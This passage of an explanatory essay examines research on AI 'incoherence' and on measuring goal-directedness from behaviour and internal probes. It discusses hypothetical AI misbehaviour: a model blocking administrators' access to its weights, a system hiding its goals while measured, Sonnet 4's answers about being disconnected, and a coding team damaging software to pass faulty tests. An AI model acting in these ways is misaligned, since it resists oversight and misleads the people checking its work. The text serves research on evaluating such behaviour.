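On every kind of task, incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. But Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

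Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the incoherence, though. When the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may often be a sign that the model has gone wrong.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, but Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but the Llama 3 models did not.

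Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

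Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 reduced incoherence, as one would expect, because variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a database, which can't be repeated and averaged.

The measure assumes that the answer key is right. If it isn't, a model that always answers correctly will appear to have a consistent bias. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the bias measured on that benchmark may therefore come from faulty tests. Mistakes in the key could also make strong models look too consistent on easy questions, where they would account for a larger share of the models' few remaining errors.

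### Three properties with one name

Anthropic, in its blog post on the paper, described incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". That describes much more than the paper's technical measure, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, objects that the paper and its publicity moved between the technical and ordinary meanings of the word. By the technical definition, a rock is perfectly coherent. A model with tiny errors, almost all of them from variance, is extremely incoherent, but that doesn't show whether it pursues goals.

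The discussion under the essay helps to separate three properties:

- The parts of a system work together and don't undermine one another.
- Its behaviour fits one simple goal.
- Its results vary little when it repeats a task.

In this criterion, internal coherence means that a system's parts work together. Familiar examples show that a system can have any of these properties without the others.

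| System | Parts work together | Fits one simple goal | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater at 70 and cooler at 60 in one room | No | Only while both are running | Yes |
| Program that plays rock-paper-scissors as well as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maria, with her cello, football, motorcycles and Finnish | Yes | No | Perhaps |

The game-playing program has high variance because an opponent could exploit any predictable pattern. One commenter made this point about games in general, and added that an AI system that wrote the same story every time would be useless for creative writing. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a correct result, but it would arise if a tester applied their measure to negotiation or cybersecurity.

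Another commenter gave the example of a student who memorises theorems without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics. The student can solve more problems, but their knowledge is less integrated. In this sense, capability can grow while coherence falls, much as Sohl-Dickstein suggested. But unconnected new knowledge doesn't work against the old, so the student would still meet the criterion's second condition.

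In a reply, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also said they hadn't studied whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. That would be more informative about the coherence of a single run. An agent might fix a bug in a different way in each of 30 attempts without contradicting itself in any of them. It would have more variance than an agent that undermines itself in all 30 by starting a fix, forgetting what it was doing and reversing its own changes.

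### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that bias would dominate in systems trained on a badly chosen objective, and they recommend more research on that problem.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a system pursues a goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they couldn't reach it, not because they were aiming elsewhere, but both kinds of failure count as bias. And a system that was hiding its goals would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its few visible errors could be as random as any other system's.

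A commenter, David Johnston, defends the relevance of the results. One well-known theory of dangerous AI predicts that systems will become good at achieving things in new situations before they reliably aim at the right things. Such a system should fail consistently, like an AI player that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. Mostly random failures would be some evidence against the theory. Johnston also argues that a capable system that chose a goal at random each day would be unstable, because it might forget the previous day's goal and undo its work.

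Johnston's reasoning is sound, but most of the tasks provide little evidence about hidden goals. A science question offers no opportunity to pursue a hidden goal, so random errors on it are only weak evidence against one. The safety questions are more relevant. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, which suggests that it had no settled view. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, and a model's answers about disconnection may not match its behavior.

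Incoherence wouldn't make a powerful system safe. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observed that its argument seems to assume that agents can harm only those less coherent than themselves. If the survey is right, people are less coherent than most animals, but people still harm animals.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

A measure of goal-directedness can be used with any goal a tester proposes, whereas the hot mess measure requires a correct result. The measure MacDermott and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied earlier to a mouse in a maze, is based on entropy, or how unpredictable a choice is. It measures how much better a model of an agent that imperfectly pursues the goal predicts the system's behavior than random choice does.

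Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might have the goal of blocking administrators' access to its weights. Suppose that it repeatedly chooses between blocking the access and leaving it alone, and blocks it with probability *p*, which is at least one half. In this simple case, the measure comes to

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A model that blocks access half the time scores 0, one that blocks it 90 percent of the time scores about 0.53, and one that always blocks it scores 1.

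A high score doesn't show that blocking access is the model's goal. The model might be following a security rule that requires the same thing. A tester could include cases in which the rule requires administrators to keep their access, and see which goal still predicts the model's choice.

A low score can also mislead. If the model has no means of blocking access, its choices can't affect the outcome, and it scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this doesn't strictly show that the goal is absent, since any behaviour would get the same score. A safety test that gives a model no opportunity to misbehave therefore provides no evidence that it wouldn't if it could. Similarly, the measure would give the rock-paper-scissors program no credit for trying to win against a perfect opponent, because every move does equally well on average.

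In 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness, which accounts for ability, to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model has all the skills to complete 80 of 100 tasks but completes only 60, a lack of those skills can't explain 20 of its failures. They found that most of the models did not fully use their abilities. This may be evidence of weak goal-directedness, but it could also mean that the models have each skill but are bad at combining them.

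These measures become much harder to use when several agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice looking for the same cheese. If one sees the other turn away, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. The standard causal models assume that influence never runs in a circle. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so a team of 100 subagents would be far too large for them. A tester could avoid this problem by replacing all but one of the subagents with scripts that always respond in the same way, then measuring the remaining one. This would show how that subagent behaves with predictable partners, but perhaps not with real ones.

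### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity more completely than a brain's. They often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise some property of the model from this activity. Xu and Rivera's classifiers are an example.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that a measurement shows only how well a model fits applies to probes as much as to behavioural tests. To apply the criterion, we only need to know which of several models fits best, but choosing the candidates is harder for AI than for animals. A biologist studying a jay can start with food, safety and offspring, whereas nobody knows in advance what goals a language model might have picked up in training.

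Internal evidence is more useful when researchers can alter the internal states they find. Suppose a probe identifies a state that seems to represent "the tests must pass". If altering this state makes the model stop working towards passing the tests, whatever tools it is using, the state probably helps to direct the behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have detected only that the model's input mentions tests.

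### Testing a team of instances

Suppose one instance of a language model writes code, another reviews it, and we want to test whether the pair pursues the goal of producing working software. We give the pair 100 bugs to fix, 20 of which come with a test that is wrong. For those 20, the only way to pass the test is to make the software worse.

If the team fixes the first 80 bugs and reports the 20 faulty tests, it passes the coherence test for the proposed endpoint. If it fixes the 80 bugs and then damages the software to satisfy the faulty tests, it fails for that endpoint. Its parts may still be entirely coherent, because a model of a single agent with the goal of passing tests would predict everything the team did.

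The team could also divide, with the programmer changing the code to pass a faulty test and the reviewer changing it back until they run out of time. A tester could then remove the reviewer, just as someone unplugged the cooler to find out what the heater was doing. If the programmer then makes the code pass the test and stops, the model that treats the team as divided was right about the programmer's goal.

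Repeating the whole experiment 30 times wouldn't reveal this conflict, because the two instances might have the same argument every time. The hot mess measure could also rank the teams in the wrong order. If passing the tests counted as the correct result, the team that damaged the software would have no error, and the team that reported the faulty tests would have a consistent bias.
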